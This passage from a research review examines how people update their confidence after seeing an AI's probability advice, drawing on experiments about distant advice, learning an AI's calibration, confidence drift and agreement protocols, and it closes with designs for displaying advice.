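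In the human-advice experiments, people estimated years, kilometres and calories, not probabilities. A historian's date can be absurdly far from your own estimate, but if you start at 60%, a higher probability can be at most 40 points away. Advice of 99% may still look suspicious for reasons other than distance, for instance if a faulty AI tends to produce extreme figures. The experiments didn't test that kind of doubt.

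### Distant advice from algorithms

The GPs in the cancer study did work with probabilities. On average, their estimates started 16.5 percentage points from the algorithm's figure and moved 10.2 points towards it, and they moved further when the gap was larger. By contrast, in an earlier interview study that Pálfi and colleagues cite, experienced GPs said they ignored an algorithm when it conflicted with their own judgement.

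The fitted curve flattens slightly as the gap grows. Widening the gap by one point adds 0.78 points to the shift when the gap is close to zero, and about 0.54 when it is 60 points. The curve would turn down only at a gap of 195 points, but the gap can't exceed 100. Even with the strongest bend inside the 95% confidence interval, the curve wouldn't turn down until about 130.

This is the best evidence against a reversal with algorithmic advice, but Pálfi and colleagues didn't randomly assign the gaps between the GPs' estimates and the algorithm's. The algorithm's risk estimate was below 6% for 12 of the 20 patients, so a 20-point gap for one of them means the GP started far too high. GPs whose guesses were wild may have welcomed the correction. The result is therefore stronger for low advice that lowers an estimate than for high advice that raises one.

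Other studies of advice from machines disagree about how the weight people give advice changes with its distance from their own judgement. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review, cites a laboratory experiment in which people were more likely to follow an expert AI when its recommendation was close to their own judgement. It calls for tests with finer measures of distance. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found more weight on distant advice and another that found no effect of distance. None of these results implies a reversal, since a weight that rises or stays constant makes the shift grow with distance. People also shifted a lot after being contradicted in the age-judgment experiment, and those with the firmest beliefs moved furthest.

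### Averages that hide reversals

Suppose two people have the same confidence before seeing an AI's advice. When the advice rises from 70% to 90%, one person's revised confidence rises from 65% to 85%, and the other's falls from 65% to 60%. Their average rises from 65% to 72.5%, although the second person responded backwards. If everyone in a group responds like one of these two people, the average will rise as long as fewer than 80% respond backwards.

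The same problem can occur within one person's answers. About 29% of the GPs' responses ignored the algorithm, 27% adopted its figure exactly, and only 12% ended near the midpoint. A smooth curve fitted to such answers describes how the mix of these responses changes, and few individual answers lie on it.

A doctor might start at 60% confidence, always adopt advice of 70%, but adopt advice of 90% only half the time and otherwise stay at 60%. The doctor's average confidence would then be 70% after the 70% advice and 75% after the 90% advice. But if the doctor treats patients only when confidence is above 65%, the 70% advice always leads to treatment and the 90% advice does so only half the time, which a hospital that looked only at average confidence would miss.

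Schultze and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, at least for human advice. The share of people who ignored the advice fell quickly as it moved away from their first answer, then levelled off at between a fifth and two-fifths. For people to respond like the doctor in the example, that share would have to rise again for distant advice.

Researchers often replace negative weights with zero, which makes reversals harder to find because someone who moves away from the advice counts as not having moved. Schultze and colleagues did this, and so did Pálfi and colleagues, though few GPs moved the wrong way. Love and colleagues found that 26% of the weights in their data were below zero or above one. They attributed this mainly to imprecise mouse movements, since many recommendations were very close to the first answer. Setting such values to zero or one can therefore make it look as if many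 people ignore the advice completely or adopt it exactly.

Love and colleagues came closest to testing individuals with machine advice. In each of 105 trials, their 89 participants judged the balance of blue and orange in a moving display, then judged it again. In about four-fifths of the trials, they saw a recommendation on a scale before the second judgement. The recommendations were accurate at first, then poor for a while, then accurate again. For each participant, the researchers compared three models of how far the second judgement shifted towards the recommendation. The shift could grow in proportion to the distance between the first judgement and the recommendation, faster than that, or more slowly. The third model describes someone who doubts the machine when its recommendation is far from their own judgement.

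Proportional shifts were the most common, and the model that assumes them fitted 36 people best in both accurate phases. The doubting model fitted nobody best in both. Even in that model, the shift grows with the square root of the distance, so it grows more slowly at larger distances but never shrinks. No model allowed for responding backwards, so the comparison couldn't have identified anyone who did.

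The labels also seem unreliable. The proportional model fitted 63 people best in the first phase and 50 in the last. If a person's two labels were unrelated, we would expect about 35 people to get the proportional label in both phases, which is almost exactly the number observed. For the faster-growing model, the expected and observed numbers are both four. So either people changed strategy between phases, or the short phases and small distances gave too little information to classify them.

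### A design that would find them

To detect backward responses, an experimenter needs many answers from each person, given with nearly the same confidence before advice, and must vary the advised probability at random. The task should be uniform, like the coloured display, but with a yes-or-no outcome such as whether blue is in the majority. The experimenter could choose displays that leave most people around 60% sure. After each first answer, the participant would usually see advice of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95%. Sometimes they would see no advice, to measure the effect of a second look alone. Participants wouldn't find out whether they had been right until the end, so that feedback didn't change their trust in the AI.

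The number of answers needed to detect a fall in the average shift between two advised probabilities depends mostly on how much a person's shifts vary. If their standard deviation is 25 points, the experimenter needs about 98 answers at each probability for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall at the 5% significance level. A five-point fall takes about 392 at each. If a uniform task cuts the standard deviation to ten points, 63 answers at each probability are enough to detect the five-point fall. Testing five probabilities would then take about 315 trials, which is feasible over a few sessions.

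Participants have good reason to discount advice if they notice that it depends on their own answer or carries no information. Yaniv's constructed advice reduced the average error only from 65.6 to 63.4 years, while the real estimates reduced it from 50.1 to 40.2. One solution is to run several real AI models on each display in advance and show the figure from one of them, chosen at random. The experimenter can then truthfully tell participants where the figures come from and how often displays given each figure had a blue majority.

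Even if none of 100 participants became less confident as the advised probability rose, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about five of them for each pair of probabilities compared. The experimenter should therefore look for reversals in one session and test only those in another. If a person is less confident after advice of 90% than after advice of 70% in both sessions, that is much stronger evidence of a reversal than a drop in one session.

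## What do people learn from repeated exposure to an AI's probabilities?

People who find out each time whether an AI was right can learn in under ten minutes that its probabilities run too high or too low, and a little over half can learn that a higher probability means the AI is more likely to be wrong. So people start by assuming that a higher probability should make them more confident, but experience can change that assumption, at least when feedback is immediate and clear. Repeated exposure can also change how sure people are before they see any advice.

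### Learning what the numbers mean

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds each with one of four simulated AIs. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as more numerous and its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The two colours always had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure could help participants judge the AI's answer. Each AI was right half the time.

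| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first ten rounds | Participants' accuracy, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. People with the reversed AI did worse than guessing in the first ten rounds because many started out assuming that high confidence was a sign the AI was right. They then improved by 27 percentage points, about as much as the other groups, but from a much lower start.

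Participants predicted whether the AI was right. The experiment tests whether people can learn how much more often each probability appears when the AI is right than when it is wrong, which they would need to know to apply Bayes' rule. It doesn't measure revised confidence, because participants did not give their own probability for the outcome and then revise it after seeing the advice.

These AIs made learning unusually easy. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that the standard AI was right about 96% of the time when it gave 60% and about 4% of the time when it gave 40%, so it was not calibrated. Participants mainly had to find the boundary between the figures that went with right answers and those that went with wrong ones, and someone who found it could be correct in 97% of rounds. A calibrated AI is wrong a fifth of the time when it gives 80%, so users would learn much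 less from each round and would probably take longer to notice a reversal.

### Why many people failed with the reversed scale

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which each person translates the AI's confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The intercept $b$ is the person's baseline trust, which alone determines $v$ when the AI gives 50%. The slope $w$ is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. If $w$ is positive, higher confidence makes the AI seem more reliable, and if $w$ is negative, it does the opposite.

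After each round, the person compares $v$ with the result $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ can differ between rounds when the AI was right and rounds when it was wrong. This learning rule is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule from research on conditioning.

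Suppose someone starts with $b$ and $w$ both at 0.6, close to the estimated averages, and the reversed AI gives 80%. The person puts the chance that the AI is right at 81%, but the AI is wrong. People who mastered the reversed scale had an average $\alpha_w$ of 0.50 after an AI error. At that rate, the slope $w$ would drop from 0.6 to 0.04, so a single error would almost eliminate the person's belief that the AI is more likely to be right when it gives a higher probability. People who didn't master the scale had an average rate of 0.015, which would lower the slope only to 0.58.

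With the overconfident and underconfident AIs, people mostly had to change their baseline trust. When the overconfident AI gave 50%, the modelled chance that a participant would judge it right fell from 65% at the start to 13% at the end. When the underconfident AI gave 50%, that chance rose from 64% to 92%. With the reversed scale, people had to learn to trust the AI less, rather than more, as its stated probability rose.

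Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they were correct in more than 60% of the last 20 rounds. By this test, 44% of those with the reversed AI failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The test is rough, since someone who guessed throughout would have a 13% chance of passing, and someone whose true accuracy was 70% would have a 23% chance of failing. The average slope of those who failed ended at 0.01, so as a group they had learned to stop taking high confidence as a good sign, but had not begun to take it as a bad one. The learners' average slope ended at −2.15.

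The model doesn't fully explain why some people learned and others did not. It estimates the learning rates from the same answers that define the two groups, so a low rate is partly another way of describing the failure to learn. Li and Steyvers think the people who failed could not override their initial expectation, which is consistent with the poor start. Low stakes may also have contributed, since people earned one cent for each correct answer.

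Some people seem not to have had that expectation. The initial slopes have a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.8. If they follow a normal distribution, about 35% of people started with a negative slope, as though they trusted the AI less when it was more confident. A handful of yes-or-no answers can't establish this for any one person, but the estimated spread is another reason not to assume that the average tendency holds for everyone.

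The slope also measures belief only indirectly. Under the model, someone who thinks the AI is 60% likely to be right will judge it right 60% of the time. But someone who always picks the more likely answer would judge it right every time, so their slope would appear much steeper than their beliefs justify.

### Learning how often an AI is right

People can observe an AI's track record even when it gives no probabilities. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) set a simulated AI's accuracy at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a trip and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Their 240 participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying orders. In each round, they chose whether to answer or leave it to the AI, saw the correct answer, and stated how likely the AI was to be right next time. A later reanalysis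 of these 7,200 trials found that two-thirds of the stated beliefs did not change.

How far a belief should move depends on how firmly the person holds it. Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Suppose someone at 70% replies 76% and 56%. They are treating their belief like a record of four past answers, 2.8 of them right, since one more right answer would make it 3.8 out of 5 (76%) and one more wrong answer would make it 2.8 out of 5 (56%). Each new answer lengthens the record, so later answers should move the belief less.

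People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but at about half the Bayesian rate (0.52). The person in the example would move to about 73% after a right answer, or 63% after a wrong one. People may have reacted too little to the evidence or, because the benchmark comes from their own predictions, they may have overestimated in advance how much they would react. Only 3,430 updates passed the strictest checks on whether those predictions made sense, but looser checks gave similar rates of 0.47 to 0.49.

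A rate of one half also doesn't mean that people typically moved half as far as they should. If two-thirds of beliefs stayed the same regardless of how much they should have changed, the other third must have moved, on average, about 1.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. People who ended one task with a belief ten points higher started the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues call this a departure from rationality, since in their view a rational user would start afresh. But participants used the same AI each time and couldn't know that the experimenters had set its accuracy separately for each of the three tasks, so they could reasonably take good performance in one task as weak evidence about another.

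People also learn different things from a track record depending on whose record they think it is. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and analysed the answers of 810. Some read that the sequences showed an AI's predictions of share prices, others a person's predictions, and the rest rolls of a die against a fixed but unknown threshold. After each sequence, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success.

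When most of the eight outcomes were successes instead of failures, the share of participants who counted on another success was 56 percentage points higher for the AI, 61 points higher for the human forecaster and 30 points higher for the die. The die clearly differs from the other two sources, but it is not clear that the AI and the human differ from each other. The gap between them is statistically significant in a regression on all the answers, but not in a simpler test that gives each participant one score. The simpler test is safer here because the regression accounts for differences in people's general optimism but not in how strongly they react to past successes, so it can make a chance difference between groups look significant.

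People reacted least to the die, although its record was informative. If all six thresholds are equally likely, six successes in eight rolls imply a 70% chance of another, and two successes imply 30%. A person who counts on success whenever it is more likely than not should therefore say yes after six successes and no after two. By contrast, forecasts of share prices are rarely much better than chance, so eight of them reveal little about the forecaster. Participants evidently took the AI's record as a sign of skill, much as they did a person's.

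### How many cases does it take to learn a good policy?

Someone who has learned to read an AI's scale may still decide badly if the right reading depends on their own confidence. In the example of patients with a misleading shadow on their scans, a doctor with 60% confidence should treat after advice of 40% but not after advice of 50%, while a doctor with 50% confidence should do the opposite. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ask how much experience a person would need to learn such patterns. Their measure is regret, the total utility a learner loses compared with someone who follows the best policy from the first case.

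Let $H$ be the number of levels of own confidence, $B$ the number of levels of advice and $T$ the number of cases. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, for any method of learning, there are decision problems in which the expected regret is at least proportional to

$$\sqrt{H\,B\,T}.$$

Four levels of a person's own confidence and 12 levels of AI advice make 48 combinations. In the worst case, outcomes for one combination give no information about the others, so the person must learn about each one separately.

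Alignment, under which the true chance never falls when both figures rise or stay equal, reduces the problem to four cut-offs, one for each level of own confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a method whose expected regret is then at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{H\,T\,\log T}.$$

The number of levels of advice no longer appears because each case provides evidence about every possible cut-off. Suppose a doctor starts at 60%, the AI advises 70%, and the patient turns out to be ill. Every cut-off below 70% would have led to the right decision, and the rest to the wrong one. The method keeps a running score for each cut-off and uses the one with the best score so far.

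The table shows both expressions after 1,000 cases, with four levels of the person's own confidence. The expressions leave out unknown constant multipliers, so the columns can't be compared with each other, but each column shows how its expression changes as the AI reports finer probabilities.

| Levels of advice | Without alignment, at least proportional to | With alignment, at most proportional to |
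|---|---|---|
| 12 | 219 | 166 |
| 100 | 632 | 166 |

A second theorem tightens the bound for the aligned case to $\sqrt{T\log T}$ when $H$, the number of levels of the learner's own confidence, is small compared with $(\log T)^2$. The proof still leaves the fourth root of $H$ in the bound, which is about 1.4 for four levels, so own confidence matters less but drops out only if we treat $H$ as fixed. Both bounds for the aligned case require the learner to see the outcome whichever decision they make, so neither applies to a bank that sees repayment only on the loans it grants.

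Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method on recorded answers from the card game and the four online tasks. They used four levels of people's own confidence, with up to 13 levels of advice in the card game and 10 in the online tasks. They compared the method with a simple learner that keeps separate scores for each combination of confidence and advice, and with two established algorithms that also assume the true chance rises with the advice. All three methods that make this assumption had lower regret than the simple learner in every card-game group and in every online task except the census one, even though none of the data were perfectly aligned. These methods require only that the true chance rises with the advice at each level of own confidence, which is one part of alignment and was roughly true everywhere except in the census task.

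When the assumption is badly wrong, more experience does not help. In the six-group example, the best policy scores 0.80, but a learner who looks only for cut-offs would settle at 0.70 however many patients they saw. The learner with separate scores would make more mistakes at first but eventually reach 0.80.

These tests don't show that people learn this way. Each simulated learner went through about 1,900 to 4,700 answers pooled from many participants, whereas a player in the card game had 24 rounds. Corvelo Benz and colleagues say their algorithms are meant to show how hard the learning problem is, not to replace the person. The lower bound applies to people as well as software, but the upper bound holds for a method with a perfect memory. So alignment makes fast learning possible but doesn't guarantee that people will learn fast.

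In the model Li and Steyvers fitted to their participants, people instead adjust the two parameters of a single curve. Such a curve can be learned from few examples, which may be why people adapted so quickly to the overconfident AI. But it could not represent a reversal that occurs only when the person's own confidence is 60%.

### Own confidence that drifts towards the AI's

The learning theory treats a person's own confidence as a fixed feature of each case. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that this confidence changes with exposure to an AI. In the study, 270 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. Even when working with the AI, they gave their own answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of the questions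 it answered, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to 80.4% during the middle stage, and was still closer than at the start after the AI was removed. Their accuracy, which averaged 64%, did not change. The drift was about the same whether the AI acted as an adviser, an equal partner or the decision maker while the person watched. Li and colleagues call the drift "confidence alignment", but the term does not refer to how closely the two figures match the true chance of an outcome.

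The drift worsened calibration for most participants, because during the middle stage 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI. People's confidence also became less informative about their ability, as its correlation with their accuracy fell from 0.17 at the start to 0.03 by the last stage.

Feedback weakened the drift of people's confidence toward the AI's. Among participants who were told after each question whether they had been right, confidence in the last stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than it was at the start. This makes sense, because their own results were a better guide to how sure they should be.

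However, everyone in the experiment saw an AI with the same average confidence, and no group answered all 120 questions without an AI. Li and colleagues point out that the AI didn't simply make everyone surer, because some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. But practice alone might have raised most people's confidence, and people with unusually high averages in one stage tend to have less extreme ones in the next, so the two effects together could produce the same pattern. A comparison with an AI whose confidence averaged 65% would be a stronger test.

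If the drift is real, it complicates the repair that adjusts an AI's figure according to the person's own confidence. Suppose a hospital fits its table of repaired figures before its doctors have used the AI. If the doctors later give 70% to patients they would once have given 60%, the software will look those patients up in the wrong row. The hospital would have to keep collecting the doctors' first answers and the outcomes, and refit the table from time to time.

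### A cautious display that improved calibration

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) varied how certain an AI appeared while keeping its accuracy the same. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many of them. They first judged 100 images and saw the true answer after each, then judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction after each instead. Finally, they judged 180 images with no AI and no feedback.

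The AI was a neural network that was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. One group saw its original probabilities, which were much too cautious for its accuracy because its developers had trained it to predict human probability judgments. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were 10% or less, or 90% or more, for over 80% of the images. The third group saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

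Only the group that saw the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. At the start, the typical gap between the probabilities people gave and how often the cells were blasts was about 25 percentage points in every group. It fell to about 20 points in the cautious group and stayed roughly the same in the other two. According to the fitted calibration curve, cells that the cautious group rated 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 68% of the time before the group saw the AI and about 77% of the time afterwards.

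Hegeman and colleagues favour the explanation that the cautious display suited the learners. Participants classified about 70% of cells correctly but gave extreme probabilities almost half the time. Near-certainty can be justified for an AI that is right 94% of the time, but not for users who are less accurate. The original figures happened to be closer to the confidence a novice should have.

People could have improved by becoming more cautious about every cell or by learning which cells are hard to classify. To separate these possibilities, Hegeman and colleagues recalibrated each person's answers from before and after exposure to the AI, which cancels any uniform shift towards 50%. If people had learned which cells deserved more doubt, their recalibrated answers would separate easy cells from hard ones better than before. The answers improved only slightly by this measure, and no more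 in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw labels. Accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups. People seem to have become more cautious overall, not better at judging individual cells.

This experiment supports the idea of drift, but only in one direction. The cautious AI made people's answers less extreme, but the very certain one did not make them noticeably more extreme. Many answers were already close to 0% or 100%, so they may have had little room to move. The 100 rounds of feedback at the start may also have kept people from becoming more extreme. Hegeman and colleagues tested people in the same session, so the improvement may not last.

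A display that teaches people caution may not be the best one for the decision at hand. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that showing an AI as more confident than it is can improve the answers people give with its help. Here, a display that understated the AI's certainty improved the answers people gave without it. Hegeman and colleagues suggest treating teaching and decision support separately. They think users should still have access to the model's calibrated probability, and that anyone who shows an adjusted figure for teaching should say it is adjusted.

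## What can models assume about people who do not follow Bayes' rule?

Models of AI advice can replace Bayes' rule with monotonicity, the assumption that people's confidence rises with the probability the AI advises. The other replacements require either skills that most people lack or data on how people respond to the advice. Monotonicity requires little skill and no such data, but it guarantees little unless the AI is aligned with the person. It is also not simply a weaker form of rationality, because someone who knows exactly how their own information relates to the AI's may have good reason to violate it.

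### Perfect reasoning from a shared prior

The strongest assumption is that two people follow Bayes' rule exactly and share a prior, meaning they give every possible event the same probability before seeing any evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two such people have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for an event, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the proof also requires common knowledge of which prior they share and of the fact that both update it by Bayes' rule.

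People can reach agreement by exchanging probabilities, without describing their evidence. Suppose a patient is ill if exactly one of two blood markers is present, and each marker is present in 60% of patients, independently of the other. One doctor tests for the first marker and another tests for the second. A doctor who finds a marker puts the chance of illness at 40%, because the patient is ill only if the other marker is absent. A doctor who does not find one puts the chance at 60%.

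| First marker | Second marker | First doctor's figure | Second doctor's own confidence | Second doctor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Present | Absent | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Absent | Present | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Absent | Absent | 60% | 60% | 0% |

If both markers are present, the first doctor says 40%. The second doctor infers that the first marker is present, concludes that the patient is healthy and replies 0%. The first doctor then infers that the second marker is present and also moves to 0%.

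Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if each person can receive only finitely many different pieces of information. But the two may agree on a worse figure than they would have reached by sharing their evidence. If each marker were present in exactly half of patients, both doctors would say 50% whatever they found, so they would agree at once without learning anything. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare. But if each marker were present in 51% of patients, the doctors' figures would be 49% and 51%, and rounding to the nearest five points would turn both into 50%, hiding the test results again.

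Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a common prior can, with high probability, agree to within a margin $\varepsilon$ after exchanging on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits, regardless of how much they know.

These results don't mean that a rational person should end at the AI's figure. Most AI tools give a figure but don't receive the person's reply, so the two probabilities don't become common knowledge. The gap of about 17 points that remained between the radiologists and the AI after they saw its advice therefore doesn't by itself show that they were irrational. The less realistic assumption is the shared prior, which someone new to an AI is unlikely to have.

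*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) relaxes the assumption that people follow Bayes' rule by allowing one mistake, dependence neglect, in which people count evidence they share with the AI twice. In this model, advice always helps if the AI's evidence overlaps little with the person's own. At intermediate levels of overlap, advice from a strong enough AI still helps, but advice from a weak AI does harm because of the double counting and is best withheld. However, people who also give the AI too little weight, as the radiologists seemed to, partly cancel this error. A model with dependence neglect alone could therefore imply that advice should be withheld when it would have helped them.

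### Calibration during a conversation

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayes' rule with a condition that researchers can check from records.

1. The AI gives a probability of illness based on the information it has.
2. The doctor, who may have different information, replies with a probability.
3. If the two figures are within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$, the conversation ends. Otherwise the AI gives a revised figure, the doctor replies again, and so on.
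4. Once the conversation ends, both learn whether the patient was ill, and can use this for later patients.

The condition is conversation calibration. If the AI gives $b$ and the doctor replies $r$, it requires that

$$P(Y=1\mid b,r)=r.$$

For example, among the patients for whom the AI gave 50% and the doctor replied 70%, 70% must be ill. The same must hold in every later round, whether the AI or the doctor has just given a figure, when patients are grouped by that figure and the one it answered, but not by anything said earlier. Collina and colleagues define the condition by frequencies over a long series of cases, so they need no assumptions about where the cases come from.

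Disagreement can't last because each calibrated correction makes the predictions more accurate. In the example, the AI's 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. The doctor's 70% has an average squared error of $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. The error falls by 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point disagreement. If the two still disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in at least a share $\delta$ of cases, each round lowers the average error over all cases by at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$. Squared error can't fall by more than 1 in total, so, given enough cases, the two agree to within $\varepsilon$ in all but a share $\delta$ of them after at most

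$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds. When they do, their final figures are on average more accurate than either party's first ones.

This limit doesn't depend on how complicated the evidence is, but it is far too high to be useful in a clinic. Agreement to within ten percentage points in 90% of cases could take 1,000 rounds. If the AI's first figures are calibrated, their average squared error is at most 0.25, which lowers the limit to 250. Collina and colleagues also prove how many cases are sufficient, and that number grows as $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$. For the same margins, it is a billion times an unstated constant. These are worst-case figures, and real conversations might be much shorter.

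A second version of the protocol suits people who find probabilities awkward. The doctor and the AI exchange only recommended actions, such as "treat" or "wait", and stop when each thinks the other's recommendation is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than their own. Both must still have private probabilities that are right on average for each pair of recommendations. The exchange then takes at most about $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, or 100 if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1.

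Conversation calibration is a strictly weaker assumption than Bayes' rule with a correct prior. Collina and colleagues prove that a Bayesian who knows how cases arise will satisfy it, up to chance fluctuations, no matter who they are talking to. A doctor who copies a calibrated AI also satisfies it in the first round, but a doctor who ignores an AI with useful new information does not.

The AI's half of the condition can be met, since Collina and colleagues show how to build a conversation-calibrated system around any existing model. The human half is harder to meet. In the fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants answered after seeing an AI's probability. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. If their answers had been calibrated for every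 AI probability, they would also have been calibrated overall. They were not, so these participants failed the condition in the first round.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person has a calibrated internal probability for each group of cases that look alike to them, and gives a single answer drawn at random with that probability. If 70% of the patients in such a group are ill, the doctor calls each one "ill" with a 70% chance. The doctor is not asked to state a probability. Software either combines the doctor's answer with the AI's probability or decides in advance whether the doctor or the AI should handle the case.

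The AI's figure has no effect on the person's answer in either arrangement, so the model can't describe a shift in confidence. It suits software that collects the doctor's view first, but even there its guarantees are limited. A single "ill" could come from a doctor who is 55% sure or 95% sure, and Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best way of combining the answers generally loses some of what the person knew. It is also odd to expect someone who wants to be right to answer at random, since calling every patient in the group "ill" would be correct 70% of the time, compared with 58% for random answers.

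### Designing advice around measured responses

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measure how often people decide correctly after seeing each probability, without assuming any rule for how people revise their beliefs. They define $V(x)$ as the chance of a correct decision after a message from the AI that implies a probability $x$, and assume that it depends only on $x$, not on the wording of the message or the mixture of cases behind it. Under this assumption, for example, people do equally well when they learn that the AI's figure is 70% and when they learn that it is equally likely to be 50% or 90%.

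If this holds, a designer who knows $V$ and how often the AI gives each figure can calculate the accuracy of any display, including displays that nobody has tried. The designer can also let the AI decide some cases alone. For a case with figure $x$, the best available accuracy is

$$\max\{V(x),\;x,\;1-x\},$$

where the last two terms are the AI's accuracy when it answers "true" or "false" by itself.

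To measure $V$, the researchers asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each. Participants saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true, and could search the web. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, but when it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

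The shape of $V$ determines whether vague messages can help. People were right about 73% of the time when the AI's figure was 24%, 64% when it was 57%, and 79% when it was 81%. Suppose one message covers two kinds of statement, where 42% have an AI figure of 24% and 58% have a figure of 81%. The message implies a probability of 57%, so people would be right about 64% of the time. If they saw the exact figures, they would be right about 76% of the time. Because $V$ curved upwards, the best policy was to show exact figures for every statement that people judged.

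The researchers then tested five designs on new participants, who gave 80,000 answers.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case, exact figure shown | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case, one of three levels shown | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case, no figure shown | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides when confident, exact figure shown for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
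| AI decides when confident, no case-by-case figure for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points. The first row repeats the original design, so only the other four are real tests. The largest error was for people who saw no figure, which suggests that the assumption fails slightly. Statements the AI was confident about were probably easier for people too, so they did better on the full mixture than on statements in the middle of the AI's range.

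The same problem could be larger in other settings. A Bayesian satisfies the assumption when people's information is independent of the AI's once the outcome is known, but may not when the two overlap. In the fact-checking task, the correlation between people's unaided judgments and the AI's was only 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. Agarwal and colleagues also showed every message as a probability. Other experiments have found that people combine verbal forecasts such as "likely" differently from numeric ones such as "65%", so a measurement taken with numbers may not apply to an AI that uses words.

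In a further analysis, Agarwal and colleagues inferred participants' own confidence from their answers without the AI, and estimated one revision rule for everyone. They assumed that people's revised confidence rises with their own initial confidence, but did not assume that it rises with the AI's probability. They found that it does, almost as steeply as under Bayes' rule. This is better evidence that confidence rises with the AI's probability on average than the radiology estimates, which were made by assuming that it does. But it is still an average, and nobody recorded participants' own confidence before the advice.

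The fact-checkers' main error was to trust themselves too much. In Grether's formula, their weights were 0.8 on the AI's information and 1.6 on their own, compared with about 0.3 and 0.9 for the radiologists. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. A designer therefore can't safely apply one group's weights to another.

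Researchers can also reuse measured responses when the AI improves, if people respond the same way to a given probability from the new model. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best design would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. They didn't test this on new participants, who might trust a probability from a better model more.

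### When the display itself changes the answer

In Gao and colleagues' model, people are "impressionable", meaning that the distribution of their answers can depend on the wording and layout of the AI's advice. A doctor might answer one way after seeing "90%", another after seeing "90%, but check for artefacts", and a third after seeing nothing. The model has no formula for these differences, so it allows confidence to rise or fall as the advised probability increases.

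Instead, Gao and colleagues learn from past cases which outcomes follow each display. They then choose when to consult a person, what to show and how to combine the answers. Their method guarantees that the average loss, including the cost of a person's time, will be at most slightly above that of the best policy in a list chosen beforehand. The guarantee holds for a range of costs and goals without retraining.

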